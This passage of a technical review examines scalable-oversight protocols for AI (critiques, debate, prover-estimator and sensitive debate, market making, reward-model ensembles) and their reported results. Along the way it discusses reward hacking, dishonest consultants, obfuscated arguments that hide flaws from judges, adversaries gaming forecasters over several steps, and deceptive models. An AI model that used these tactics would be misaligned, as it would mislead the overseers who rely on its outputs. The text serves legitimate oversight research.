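| Civil-service questions | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 | 82.8 |

Each test had 64 questions, so one question is worth about 1.6 points. The critique of critiques gained four points over the better of the two majority votes in mathematics, and at most about one question on each of the other tests. Wen and colleagues tried a third level only on English and mathematics. It did somewhat better, scoring 67.2% and 93.8%, which were 3.9 and 2.6 points above the best vote at seven units. Participants also became more confident with each level and usually took no longer, which may matter if the aim is to make oversight bearable.

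Wen and colleagues then asked whether people can supervise a model that outperforms them. They used harder examination questions and two versions of the Qwen2.5 model, and left out questions that a model always or never answered correctly. On mathematics, participants working alone scored 43.8%, while the larger model scored 63.3%. Participants scored 68.8% when they criticised pairs of that model's answers and 70.3% when they judged its critiques, but 65.6% when they judged its critiques of critiques.

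Accuracy fell at the third level in three of the four combinations of model and subject. Participants usually beat the model output they were judging, by one to nine points, but did slightly worse in two of the twelve comparisons. So people could improve on the work of a model that was better than they were at the original task, but adding levels didn't reliably help.

When the models criticised their own work, most of the improvement came from the first critique. Wen and colleagues used hard questions, defined as those a model had answered correctly in some, but fewer than 70%, of its attempts. On hard questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Gemma2 9B's score rose from 24.7% to 40.0% with one level of critique, then was 34.7% and 37.3% at the next two. Qwen2.5 14B improved more steadily on hard mathematics questions, but only from 31.7% to 35.9% over three levels.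 Some of the first rise may be a statistical artefact, because a model that happened to do badly on the selected questions is likely to score better the next time.

Gemma did especially poorly as a critic when the two responses disagreed. Given one correct and one incorrect response, it reached the right answer only 42.3% of the time, which is worse than choosing between them at random. When both responses were correct, it was still wrong more than a third of the time. Qwen almost always accepted a correct answer that both responses shared, but neither model reliably resolved the disagreements it found.

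### Whether the judge checks the objection

A good objection helps only if the judge examines it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this with a proposer that writes a solution and a critic that can agree or disagree with it. A weaker judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decides whether the solution is correct. The paper compared this setup with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with automatically checkable answers.

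The main measure was macro-F1. For correct solutions, an F1 score combines the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right with the share of correct solutions that the judge marks as correct. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for incorrect solutions. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly, even if most solutions are correct.

Debate improved macro-F1 over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models:

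| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

With a simpler judge prompt, the larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points, which the paper treats as the safer estimate. A second consultant didn't produce a comparable gain on the programming problems, so extra advocacy alone doesn't explain the critic's benefit.

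Macro-F1 can rise merely because a judge stops approving nearly everything. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge who approves 90% of them at random scores about 0.40, while one who approves 50% at random scores 0.50. This doesn't seem to explain the gains here. For the three pairs that benefited, the share of incorrect solutions the judge approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct ones it rejected stayed roughly the same. Approving fewer incorrect solutions is valuable in training because each such approval teaches the proposer to write more like them.

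In the successful pairs, the critic classified solutions better than the judge did from the solution alone, and the judge treated the critic's dissent as a claim to verify. In the programming problems, for example, a critic might offer an input on which the proposed program should fail. To verify the objection, the judge works through the program with that input instead of just noting that the critic disagrees and summarising both arguments.

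To measure this, the experimenters reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the correct verdict. In the three successful pairs, the judge did its own checking in 78% to 100% of these transcripts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of transcripts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. For both judges, the critic seems to have replaced checking when it should have prompted it.

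The null results can't be attributed to the judge's failure to check, because in both unsuccessful pairs the critic was also no better than the judge, to within the noise. Even a more diligent judge would have gained little from such a critic. Checking by the judge and a better critic were both missing in the same pairs, and five pairs are too few to separate their effects from each other or from general ability. In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's. The judge may have confirmed good objections, but simply copying a good critic would produce much the same score.

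Rebuttals made no measurable difference. When the experimenters removed them and left only the solution and the critic's opening statement, the judges in the successful pairs gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. For a single verdict on a checkable task, one independent objection seems to help the judge nearly as much as a full exchange. This doesn't refute the case for recursive debate, since the rebuttals in this experiment didn't have to break the dispute into ever smaller claims.

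In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people who already held mainstream or sceptical views to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Some judges heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides, and others consulted a single adviser. Those who heard the debate were 4% to 10% more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

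Debate improved accuracy by up to 15.2% (on the COVID-19 claims) for judges with mainstream views, but by 4.7% for sceptical judges who had started out wrong. The judges who most needed correcting therefore benefited least. Rahman and colleagues also tried AI judges, which were right 78.5% of the time with human-like personas and 69.8% without them. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time.

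### Letting the advisers settle it

In debate, the judge decides the dispute. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* instead encourages the two advisers, called consultants, to settle it themselves. They start with different answers. On each turn, both identify a crux (the premise, inference or smaller question behind their disagreement), update their confidence, and then either keep their own answer or adopt the other's. The discussion stops when they agree or after five turns. A weaker judge then reads the transcript and gives the final answer.

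The experiment used 620 expert-level questions that exactly one of the two consultants first answered correctly. In the debate condition, each consultant had to defend its first answer to the end, so one always argued for a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over three sets of questions and two weak judges. The last row shows what a judge would have scored by always following the stronger consultant's first answer.

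| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two consultants, no interaction | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger consultant alone | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by almost 13 points overall, but debate was a weak baseline. Choosing between the two consultants' answers by coin toss would have scored 50%. For GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution did worse than showing the judge two separate sets of arguments. Following the stronger consultant would have done better still on average, although a real overseer may not know which consultant is stronger.

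The judge had little left to decide because the consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. When they agreed, GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the consultants agreed on the right answer. The paper calls agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap", and these traps must account for most of the errors, since so few disputes were left for the judge.

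This is a strange result for an oversight method, because the consultants remove the disagreement that drew attention to the question, leaving the judge little reason to look further. The approach worked best with the weakest judges, who scored 6.3 points higher on average with it than with debate. Stronger judges did about three points better with debate, probably because they could make some use of the conflicting arguments.

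The paper assumes that the consultants try to follow their instructions and reason reliably, and acknowledges that a dishonest consultant could defeat either protocol. It also leaves out questions on which both consultants start with the same wrong answer, so the results can't show how often a shared mistake would go unnoticed.

### A better judge or a better proposer

So far, the main measure has been how often the verdict or final answer is right. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and for training it matters more how often the proposer's own solutions are correct after it has learned from the verdicts. One of these measures can improve while the other gets worse.

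Suppose a proposer writes one correct and one incorrect solution to a problem, and the judge scores them 0.8 and 0.4. If a score above 0.5 counts as approval, both verdicts are right. Now suppose the critic learns to attack everything, and the scores fall to 0.3 and 0.1. The judge now rejects the correct solution, so only half of its verdicts are right. But the correct solution still gets the higher score, so training still pushes the proposer towards it.

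Conversely, a judge may be right about 99 solutions out of 100 but give its highest score to the one it gets wrong. Training would then teach the proposer to write more solutions like that one.

In a zero-sum game, the critic has a reason to attack everything, because it gains from every rejection, deserved or not. The overlong critiques in the experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues were one example. Reinforcement learning with a critic gave the researchers a modest two-point gain, but it improved the solutions and not just the verdicts.

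Such training is expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment tested a cheaper substitute called best-of-n. It leaves the model unchanged, draws n solutions and keeps the one the judge scores highest. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. The longest version took more than 50,000 model calls and cost about $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, acted as judge.

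With a pool of N solutions, ranked from 1 for the lowest score to N for the highest, best-of-n selects the solution with rank r with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The term (r/N)ⁿ is the chance that no draw beats this solution. Subtracting ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ removes the cases in which every draw is worse, because the solution was never drawn in those cases. In a pool of 50, the top solution has a 2% chance of selection when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10, so raising n imitates stronger training pressure. The same formula describes the critic, with the ranking reversed because the critic's goal is to minimize the judge's score. In the limit of large n, the proposer chooses the solution that gets the highest score against its most damaging critique.

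Without a critic, more pressure on the proposer made it win more often on programming problems while its accuracy fell, a pattern typical of reward hacking. Adding a critic removed this effect and raised accuracy. On ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, selection against the judge had already improved accuracy by about 20 points without a critic. Surprisingly, putting pressure on the critic as well made no significant difference to the proposer's accuracy in any of the three domains. A critic that was prompted but not optimised to win provided nearly all of the benefit.

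If that finding holds up, the contest between two improving players may matter less than simply having someone raise an objection. Arcadia Alignment doesn't make that claim. Its main experiments covered only 28 questions, the estimates became noisier as the critic's selection became stricter, and a better critic may matter only after the proposer has learned to beat the ordinary critic.

A round of rebuttals raised the proposer's accuracy on the programming problems and the puzzles, but lowered it on mathematical proofs written in Lean. For those proofs, letting the proposer think for longer worked better than debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* had found that rebuttals hardly changed the judge's verdicts. Both findings can be true because a small shift in the judge's scores can change which solution ranks highest while leaving most verdicts the same. The two studies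 also used different models and mostly different tasks.

Best-of-n also selects solutions separately for each question, so it can't show a proposer learning a trick on one question and using it on all the others, as can happen in real training. To save money, the debaters worked without a private scratchpad. Critics often named several supposed flaws and withdrew them before they reached a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to doubt them.

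## Paying a player for the gap between two estimates

A critic that must name a flaw can't object when it knows an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. It could still estimate how likely each part is to be true. Prover-estimator debate and market making both use such estimates in a game where one player states a probability and another is rewarded for showing that it is wrong. Prover-estimator debate ends when a human checks one small claim, while market making ends with what the human believes after hearing the arguments.

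### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice answers a question, and Bob gives the probability that her claim is true. Each round then has four steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
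4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

In the last round, a human judges the current claim directly. Bob never has to choose which subclaim to dispute, so he doesn't need to know where the flaw is.

Bob's numbers for the subclaims imply a probability for the claim they support. If this differs from the probability he stated, and Alice named the right direction, she gains and he loses the same amount. If she named the wrong direction, she pays him. Her average gain in round k is

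rᵏ × direction × (implied probability − stated probability)

where the direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In the last round, the human's verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) replaces the implied probability. The rounds count down to zero and r is a small fraction, so the stakes rise every round. Alice can also earn a tiny opening payment, which is more likely the closer Bob's first estimate is to her answer.

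Suppose Alice correctly claims that a bridge opened before 1900, and cites a newspaper report, a dated photograph and a council ledger. The claim counts as true if at least two of the three records support it. If each record independently supports it with probability s, the claim's implied probability is 3s² − 2s³. There is one round before the human check, and r is 1/80. The table shows Alice's gains when she plays honestly against three versions of Bob.

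| Bob's estimate for the claim | His estimate for each record | Alice's gain in round 1 | Her gain at the human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.36 | about 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.0087 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, Bob underrates both the claim and the records, so his numbers are consistent, but the human check shows that they are too low. In the second, he switches to reasonable numbers for the records and is penalized because they are inconsistent with his number for the claim. He loses least by being honest from the start, in which case Alice gets only the opening payment of at most 1/6,400.

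Bob can also win an early round by telling a bigger lie. If he opens at 0.30 and then rates each record at 0.10, the implied probability falls to about 0.03. Alice said "too low", so she loses 0.0034, but she then gains 0.90 at the human check. The stakes have to rise so that the later gain outweighs the early loss.

Now suppose Alice lies, using an obfuscated proof in which one of 100 steps is false and neither player knows which. Bob can give the first step a probability of 0.99. If Alice sends that step to the human and says "too low", she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain from saying "too high" is also zero, so she cannot expect to gain by challenging Bob's estimate, even though he doesn't know where the mistake is.

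He can also reject the conclusion without contradicting himself. He gives the first step a probability of 99/100, the second 98/99 if the first is true, and so on, down to 0 for the last step if all the others are true. The product is zero, so his estimates imply that the proof fails somewhere.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob can answer 0.5 on a claim he can't assess, and Alice gains on average only if she can predict which way he is wrong. If she were instead rewarded for disagreement among a panel of solvers, she could gain from any claim that divided them.

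### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem guarantees an honest Alice a minimum reward and limits what she can earn by lying. If she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable, she can earn at least (1 − ε)/n on average, whatever Bob does. Here n is the length of the question, and ε is the size of the errors in Bob's estimates that a stable argument must tolerate. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to the fraction of her answers that are correct, divided by n, plus a small error η.

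Alice therefore benefits from being honest if she commits to a strategy first and Bob then replies as well as he can (a Stackelberg equilibrium). In any such equilibrium, she answers more than 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly, provided that nearly all of them have a stable argument she knows how to make. The ε of 0.1 in the bridge example would guarantee only 60%. Guaranteeing 99% requires an ε of 0.0025, and the stakes would then rise by a factor of 3,200 every round instead of 80.

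This result is an average over many questions, so the reward can still favour the wrong player on a particular one. The advantage of honesty is also small and shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so training needs on the order of n debates before the difference becomes visible. That is still fewer than ordinary recursive debate needs against obfuscated arguments. If the full argument has about n⁴ steps and Bob picks subclaims at random, he needs about n⁴ debates to find a single flaw.

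A bigger problem is that the theorem doesn't provide a way to find a good Bob. The proof constructs him by repeatedly finding a test that Alice could use to tell his estimates from the true answers, then correcting the estimates. Each correction uses the true answers, so nobody could carry out this procedure on a question that needs debate, as *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* acknowledges. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and gives an upper limit on the computation he needs, but training has to find him some other way.

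Bob's computation is supposed to be comparable to Alice's, but even that limit contains the factor 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. The proof treats q as a constant because it doesn't grow with n. For an ε of 0.1 and an argument with about n⁴ steps, however, the formula puts q at roughly 160 million, not counting an unspecified constant. The theorem describes how the required computation grows with longer questions, but it is little help in estimating the computation for any actual debate.

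### Arguments that depend on every step

Stability limits how much small errors in Bob's estimates can affect the conclusion. An argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε. In the bridge example, ε is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, so the conclusion's probability changes by less than 0.05.

If all three records support Alice's claim, lowering each probability from 1 to 0.9 lowers the probability of her conclusion to 0.97, which is within the limit. If only two of the records support the claim, similar errors lower the probability of the conclusion to 0.83. If the claim needs all three records, that probability falls to 0.73. Only the first argument is stable, though Alice's conclusion is true in each case.

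Without stability, Bob can hide a large lie by spreading it over many steps. For example, he can give each step of a correct 100-step proof a probability of 0.99, as if the steps were independent, which implies that the whole proof has only a 37% chance of being right. His estimate for the conclusion is far too low, but Alice can't find a step where he is off by more than 0.01.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain the requirement with a rule of thumb. If Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95%. Alice's subclaims have to work like separate pieces of evidence, so that the main claim still holds if a few fail. In a code review, for instance, she would need enough tests that the judgment of whether the program works doesn't depend on any single one.

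An honest Alice without a stable argument may lose, but a dishonest Alice still can't profit on average. The protocol therefore needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. This changes if Alice creates stability by taking a majority vote over many pieces of evidence. The evidence must then be independent, which the protocol cannot check. If the newspaper, the photograph's caption and the ledger all copied one mistaken date, the vote would be wrong however stable it looked.

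In her reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Beth Barnes, who helped identify the obfuscated argument problem, praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscation is a problem. She called the title of the original paper "a bit misleading". In her view, the difficulty was always distinguishing honest arguments from obfuscated ones. An overseer can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but this also discards good arguments. She wrote that the new protocol doesn't solve the examples she first used to describe the problem.

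Barnes also pointed out that stability excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. Irving and colleagues motivated debate with a proof thousands of pages long, which stability would rule out unless Alice could find independent evidence for its conclusion. Barnes hoped instead for a protocol that could identify when the debaters would easily spot any flawed part. For example, a mathematician may see at once that a lemma is false, even if the proof around it is long and fragile.

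Irving agreed with her assessment and said that most later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, asked whether the result should still significantly change the views of people who hadn't realised that obfuscation threatens only the usefulness of debate. That seems fair, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. The protocol makes obfuscation unprofitable under its assumptions, but it doesn't recover the honest arguments that resemble obfuscated ones.

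Irving conceded two further limits in the same discussion. Bob needs access to roughly what Alice knows, so the guarantee fails if she is a much stronger model and can hide a flaw that only she understands. The protocol can also fail because of systematic human bias: if people always find optimistic claims more probable, for example, even fully examining every subclaim could give the wrong answer. Irving considers this a particular danger when AI systems help with safety research, because people like to believe that new safety schemes will work.

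### Sensitive debate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later protocol that keeps the stability requirement but drops Bob's probabilities. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on it.

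Li and colleagues use the example of a statistical assumption that counts as justified if most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the assumption. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of finding a false one. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single false statement could overturn the majority, and Bob's chance could be as low as one in 50.

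Fractional block sensitivity extends this calculation to other kinds of argument. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of at least zero. The weights must add up to at least 1 over any set of subclaims that would change the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them. Bob chooses the weights with the smallest total that meets this condition, and that total is the sensitivity. He then picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ divided by the total.

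In the example with 66 papers, each of those papers gets a weight of 1/17, because Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of them for the majority to change. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers it is 50, and in a proof with 100 necessary steps it is 100. The protocol sets a limit, ρ, and Alice loses if the sensitivity exceeds it. (This ρ isn't the ρ in the definition of stability.)

If Alice's original answer is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of following a false subclaim in each round. After d rounds, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With a limit of 4 and three rounds, this lower bound is 1 in 64, so about 290 repetitions would catch her with 99% probability. Checking every final subclaim would take 99³ human judgements, or almost a million.

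The new guarantee holds for each question rather than on average. Honest play is a dominant strategy for both players, so neither needs to know the other's strategy to choose well. An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, and an honest Bob catches a false answer with high probability after enough repetitions. Bob doesn't have to know which subclaims are true, only how they fit together, which is much easier than producing estimates that Alice can't beat.

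These guarantees depend on the debaters being able to predict the human's judgements. Suppose the human gives a random wrong answer 1% of the time. An honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least once in 290 debates, so a single loss would no longer show that she was wrong. The overseer could compare her loss rate with the expected error rate, but distinguishing 1% from just over 2% takes many more debates.

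The protocol doesn't meet Barnes's objection, because it covers the same class of stable arguments. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. When each level of an argument has a sensitivity of ρ, any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ human answers to find a flaw reliably. For a long proof that needs every step, this amounts to checking the whole proof. Progress would require a further assumption about human judgement or what the debaters know.

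### An attempt at training

Li and colleagues expect training to reach a dominant strategy more easily than a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Bob has to keep adapting to Alice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had problems with the older protocol, prover-estimator debate. They presented their experiment at an AAAI symposium as the first full test of that protocol with language models that learn from its rewards.

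The task was QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and estimator started as identical copies of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, a very small model by current standards. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge and decided by majority vote over several checks.

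Guan and Hou trained the estimator after every batch of debates to reduce its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's verdicts of 0 or 1. They used reinforcement learning to update the prover after every fifth batch. This schedule follows the original paper's advice to update Bob several times for each update to Alice. The prover's reward encouraged it to find subclaims the estimator had misjudged and to break down claims in ways that led to correct answers.

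Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and its Brier score fluctuated throughout. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative. By one measure, its behaviour barely moved from the original model's, so a frozen prover would probably have done about as well. Models with three and eight billion parameters showed no clear improvement either, although training the largest for 120 iterations took four days.

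One transcript from the three-billion-parameter model contains little debate. The first subclaim didn't properly represent the claim it was meant to support, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave answers close to 0.5 each time, even though it had access to the passage. Those answers may have been sensible, because a subclaim with no clear role in an argument is hard to judge.

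Guan and Hou report in the abstract that the agents reached degenerate strategies, either exploiting weaknesses in the estimator or falling into uninformative play. The results fit uninformative play better than exploitation, because estimates near 0.5 are uninformative and a prover that hardly changed can't have learned much about exploiting anyone. Guan and Hou also didn't measure obfuscation or build arguments with hidden flaws, and they kept the debates shallow to save computation. They report rewards and calibration during training, but don't compare the accuracy of final answers with that of the simpler methods they describe as baselines.

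The experiment therefore tested one way of training small models, not the theorem. The theorem assumes a prover that can produce stable arguments and an estimator that replies nearly as well as possible, and the experiment had neither. The estimator had more help than the protocol allows, because Guan and Hou trained it on the judge's verdicts about individual subclaims, whereas the protocol uses a human verdict only in the last round. It still failed to improve, which suggests that the difficulty began before the strategic part of the game.

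Guan and Hou say that their results don't refute the framework, but they also call the failures structural and not a matter of scale. Their evidence can't establish this, because incoherent subclaims and an unreliable judge would be enough to explain the failures, and they list both as problems, along with model size. They sensibly propose to fix these first by checking the judge on simple claims, training the estimator separately until it is well calibrated, and only then letting the prover compete with it. If a capable prover still didn't become more honest against such an estimator, that would be much stronger evidence against this way of training.

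### Market making

Evan Hubinger proposed a different game in *AI safety via market making* (2020). A forecaster predicts what a human will believe about a question at the end of the procedure. An adversary then presents an argument, and the forecaster makes a new prediction. The adversary's reward is the size of the change. After several rounds, the human reads all the arguments and gives a final answer, and the forecaster is trained to predict that answer in every round. After training, only the forecaster is used to answer questions.

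The name comes from a comparison with a trader who can influence the event they are betting on. Suppose a share that pays $1 if the answer is "yes" costs $0.50. If the trader can raise the probability of "yes" to 0.8, a dollar buys two shares worth $1.60 on average. If they can lower it to 0.2, they make the same profit by betting on "no". So when the price stops moving, it suggests that nobody has an argument left that would change the outcome.

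Suppose the question is whether 8,633 is prime, and the forecaster first predicts a 60% chance that the human will say yes. The adversary points out that 89 × 97 = 8,633. The human can check this multiplication, so the forecaster lowers its prediction to 1%. No later argument changes the prediction, and the human answers "no". The table gives invented numbers for three attempts at this question during training.

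| Attempt | Opening prediction | After the multiplication | After any further argument | Adversary's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Later | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| At convergence | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

The hope is that, by the end, the forecaster predicts the human's final belief before the adversary has said anything. A user then gets the answer they would have reached after hearing every relevant argument, without having to hear them.

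The adversary must care only about its reward for the current step, a property that Hubinger calls myopia. Otherwise it could first point out that no prime below 50 divides 8,633, which is true and might raise the prediction from 0.60 to 0.80. It could then reveal the factors and lower the prediction to 0.01. Its total reward would be 0.20 + 0.79, or 0.99, compared with 0.59 for giving the factors at once. The adversary is rewarded for any movement in the prediction, whereas Alice in prover-estimator debate earns nothing on average from movements that she can't predict.

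Hubinger also extended the method beyond yes-or-no questions. In this version, the forecaster gives a probability distribution over all the answers a human might write, and the adversary tries to change that distribution. The adversary can argue for any answer, whereas a debate usually develops only the two debaters' positions.

### When a wrong belief is stable

A belief that no longer changes can still be false. A false argument might convince people so thoroughly that no correction works, or persuade them to ignore everything that follows. The training would then look successful, because the forecaster would predict the false belief correctly and the adversary would have no way to change it.

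Hubinger accepted that this could happen. He hoped cross-examination would help, with each new adversary questioning the previous one and exposing its lies. A misleading argument also earns nothing in the long run if another argument can undo its effect, because the forecaster learns to predict what people believe after hearing both. But this reply assumes that a correction exists and that people find it convincing. Hubinger tentatively thought the result was probably better than in ordinary debate, because the adversary isn't limited to two sides.

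A commenter on *AI safety via market making* argued that the method is also weaker than debate in what it can verify. Suppose the task is to add a long list of numbers, and the human can add only two at a time. A debate can repeatedly halve the part of the list in dispute, as in the prime-number example. In market making, the human has no reason to trust the adversary's total for half of the list, so the arguments have to cover the whole sum in small pieces.

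In reply, Hubinger suggested letting the adversary cite the forecaster's own predictions. If the forecaster predicts 40 for the first half of a list and 60 for the second, the human only needs to add 40 and 60. Once the forecaster is right about short lists, it can use those predictions to become right about longer ones.

The commenter objected that predictions could also support each other in a circle. The false claim that 8 − 5 = 2 follows from the false claim that 2 + 5 = 8, and vice versa. Anyone can see that these short equations are wrong, but with much longer ones a human might be able to check only that each follows from the other. If the forecaster predicts that people will accept both, its predictions are consistent but wrong.

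Hubinger thought that the human could, at least in theory, require each argument to depend only on simpler questions, so that every chain ends in something the human can check. For the sum of a list, an obvious simpler question is the sum of a shorter list. Simpler questions are much harder to identify in a dispute about medical ethics or economic policy. Both sides of the exchange wanted experiments on this point.

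There may also be no stable point. Suppose the question is how many of a large set of tossed coins landed heads, and the human can look at only one coin at a time. If the forecaster always gives the correct total, the adversary earns nothing. But if the adversary reveals coins at random and sometimes reveals none, the forecaster can't know which coins the human will see, so its predictions keep changing and the adversary keeps earning. Hubinger replied that a properly myopic adversary wouldn't consider how its own behavior affects the forecaster. The commenter doubted that ordinary training would produce one, even with unlimited data.

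Some questions may take far longer to settle than any in the training set. Another commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, which people are still changing their minds about. Hubinger said he couldn't predict what a trained forecaster would do in such a case, but he guessed that simply scaling up current methods would produce a deceptive model. He presented market making as a promising training target and acknowledged that getting a model to pursue it was a separate problem.

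A more recent version replaces the single forecaster with a group of language models. In *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), the models act as traders and update a shared market probability as they present evidence or steps of reasoning. Trading continues until the price settles, and the design is meant to make truthful contributions the most profitable. The paper describes the final price as the models' collective belief about the truth. But if the price depends only on that belief, no trader would have a reason to bet against a misconception that all the models share, and the price would settle on the wrong answer.

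## Lowering a claim's score when verifiers disagree

A scoring rule that lowers a claim's score when verifiers disagree misses any mistake they all share, as a market of models does. It can still help a lot when they make different mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from reward models.

### Subtracting the spread

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* subtracts λ times the variance from the average score, where λ sets the size of the penalty. It also tests another cautious rule, which uses the lowest score. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also try subtracting the standard deviation. The table applies all these rules to two invented answers.

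| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Average | Average − 0.5 × variance | Average − standard deviation | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 2.6 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The plain average prefers B, which only one model rates highly. The cautious rules all prefer A.

The variance penalty has much less effect when verifiers only vote yes or no. If a share p of them accepts a claim, its score is p − λp(1 − p). For any λ up to 1, the score rises with p, so claims rank as they would by vote count. A larger λ can make the ranking absurd. If λ is 2, a claim that one verifier in five accepts scores 0.2 − 0.32 = −0.12, while a claim that nobody accepts scores 0.

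To test the rules, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. The experimenters trained five smaller models on its preferences, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of those preferences to imitate disagreement among people. They then generated up to 12,500 answers per question and kept the one the small models scored highest.

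Using an ensemble instead of one small model improved the chosen answers, as scored by the large model, by up to about 30% with clean preferences and 75% with noisy ones. The plain average did well at first, but with noisy preferences its choices eventually got worse as the number of answers to choose from grew. This didn't happen with the variance penalty or the lowest score.

Reward hacking was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but stopping it also required a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times larger, which hurt performance. However, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a model closer to its starting point while it learns from stored data can make reward hacking worse when it later trains on new output.

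The five small reward models came from the same pretrained language model and the same data, and differed only in their random seeds. To examine what such models have in common, Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch and, for each task, made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. But on two of the tasks, when two reward models with different pretraining chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

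Reward models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same answers, so ensembles with varied pretraining worked better, though both kinds beat a single model. Even the varied ensembles shared some errors, which training then exploited. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for overall quality, while a chat assistant overused formulaic layouts. No penalty for spread in scores could have corrected this, because the reward models all scored the same faults highly.

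### How large the penalty should be

The value of λ is usually a matter of trial and error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one from a game against an imaginary adversary. The reward models' scores give a range of possible rewards for an answer. The adversary can make the low rewards more likely, but pays a price for changing the probabilities, and a number β sets that price. The worst average reward that the adversary can arrange, counting the price, is

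−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

where r is the reward and E is the average over the original scores. If β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and the result is the plain average. If β is close to zero, the result is the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the result is exactly the average minus the variance divided by 2β, so λ should be 1/(2β).

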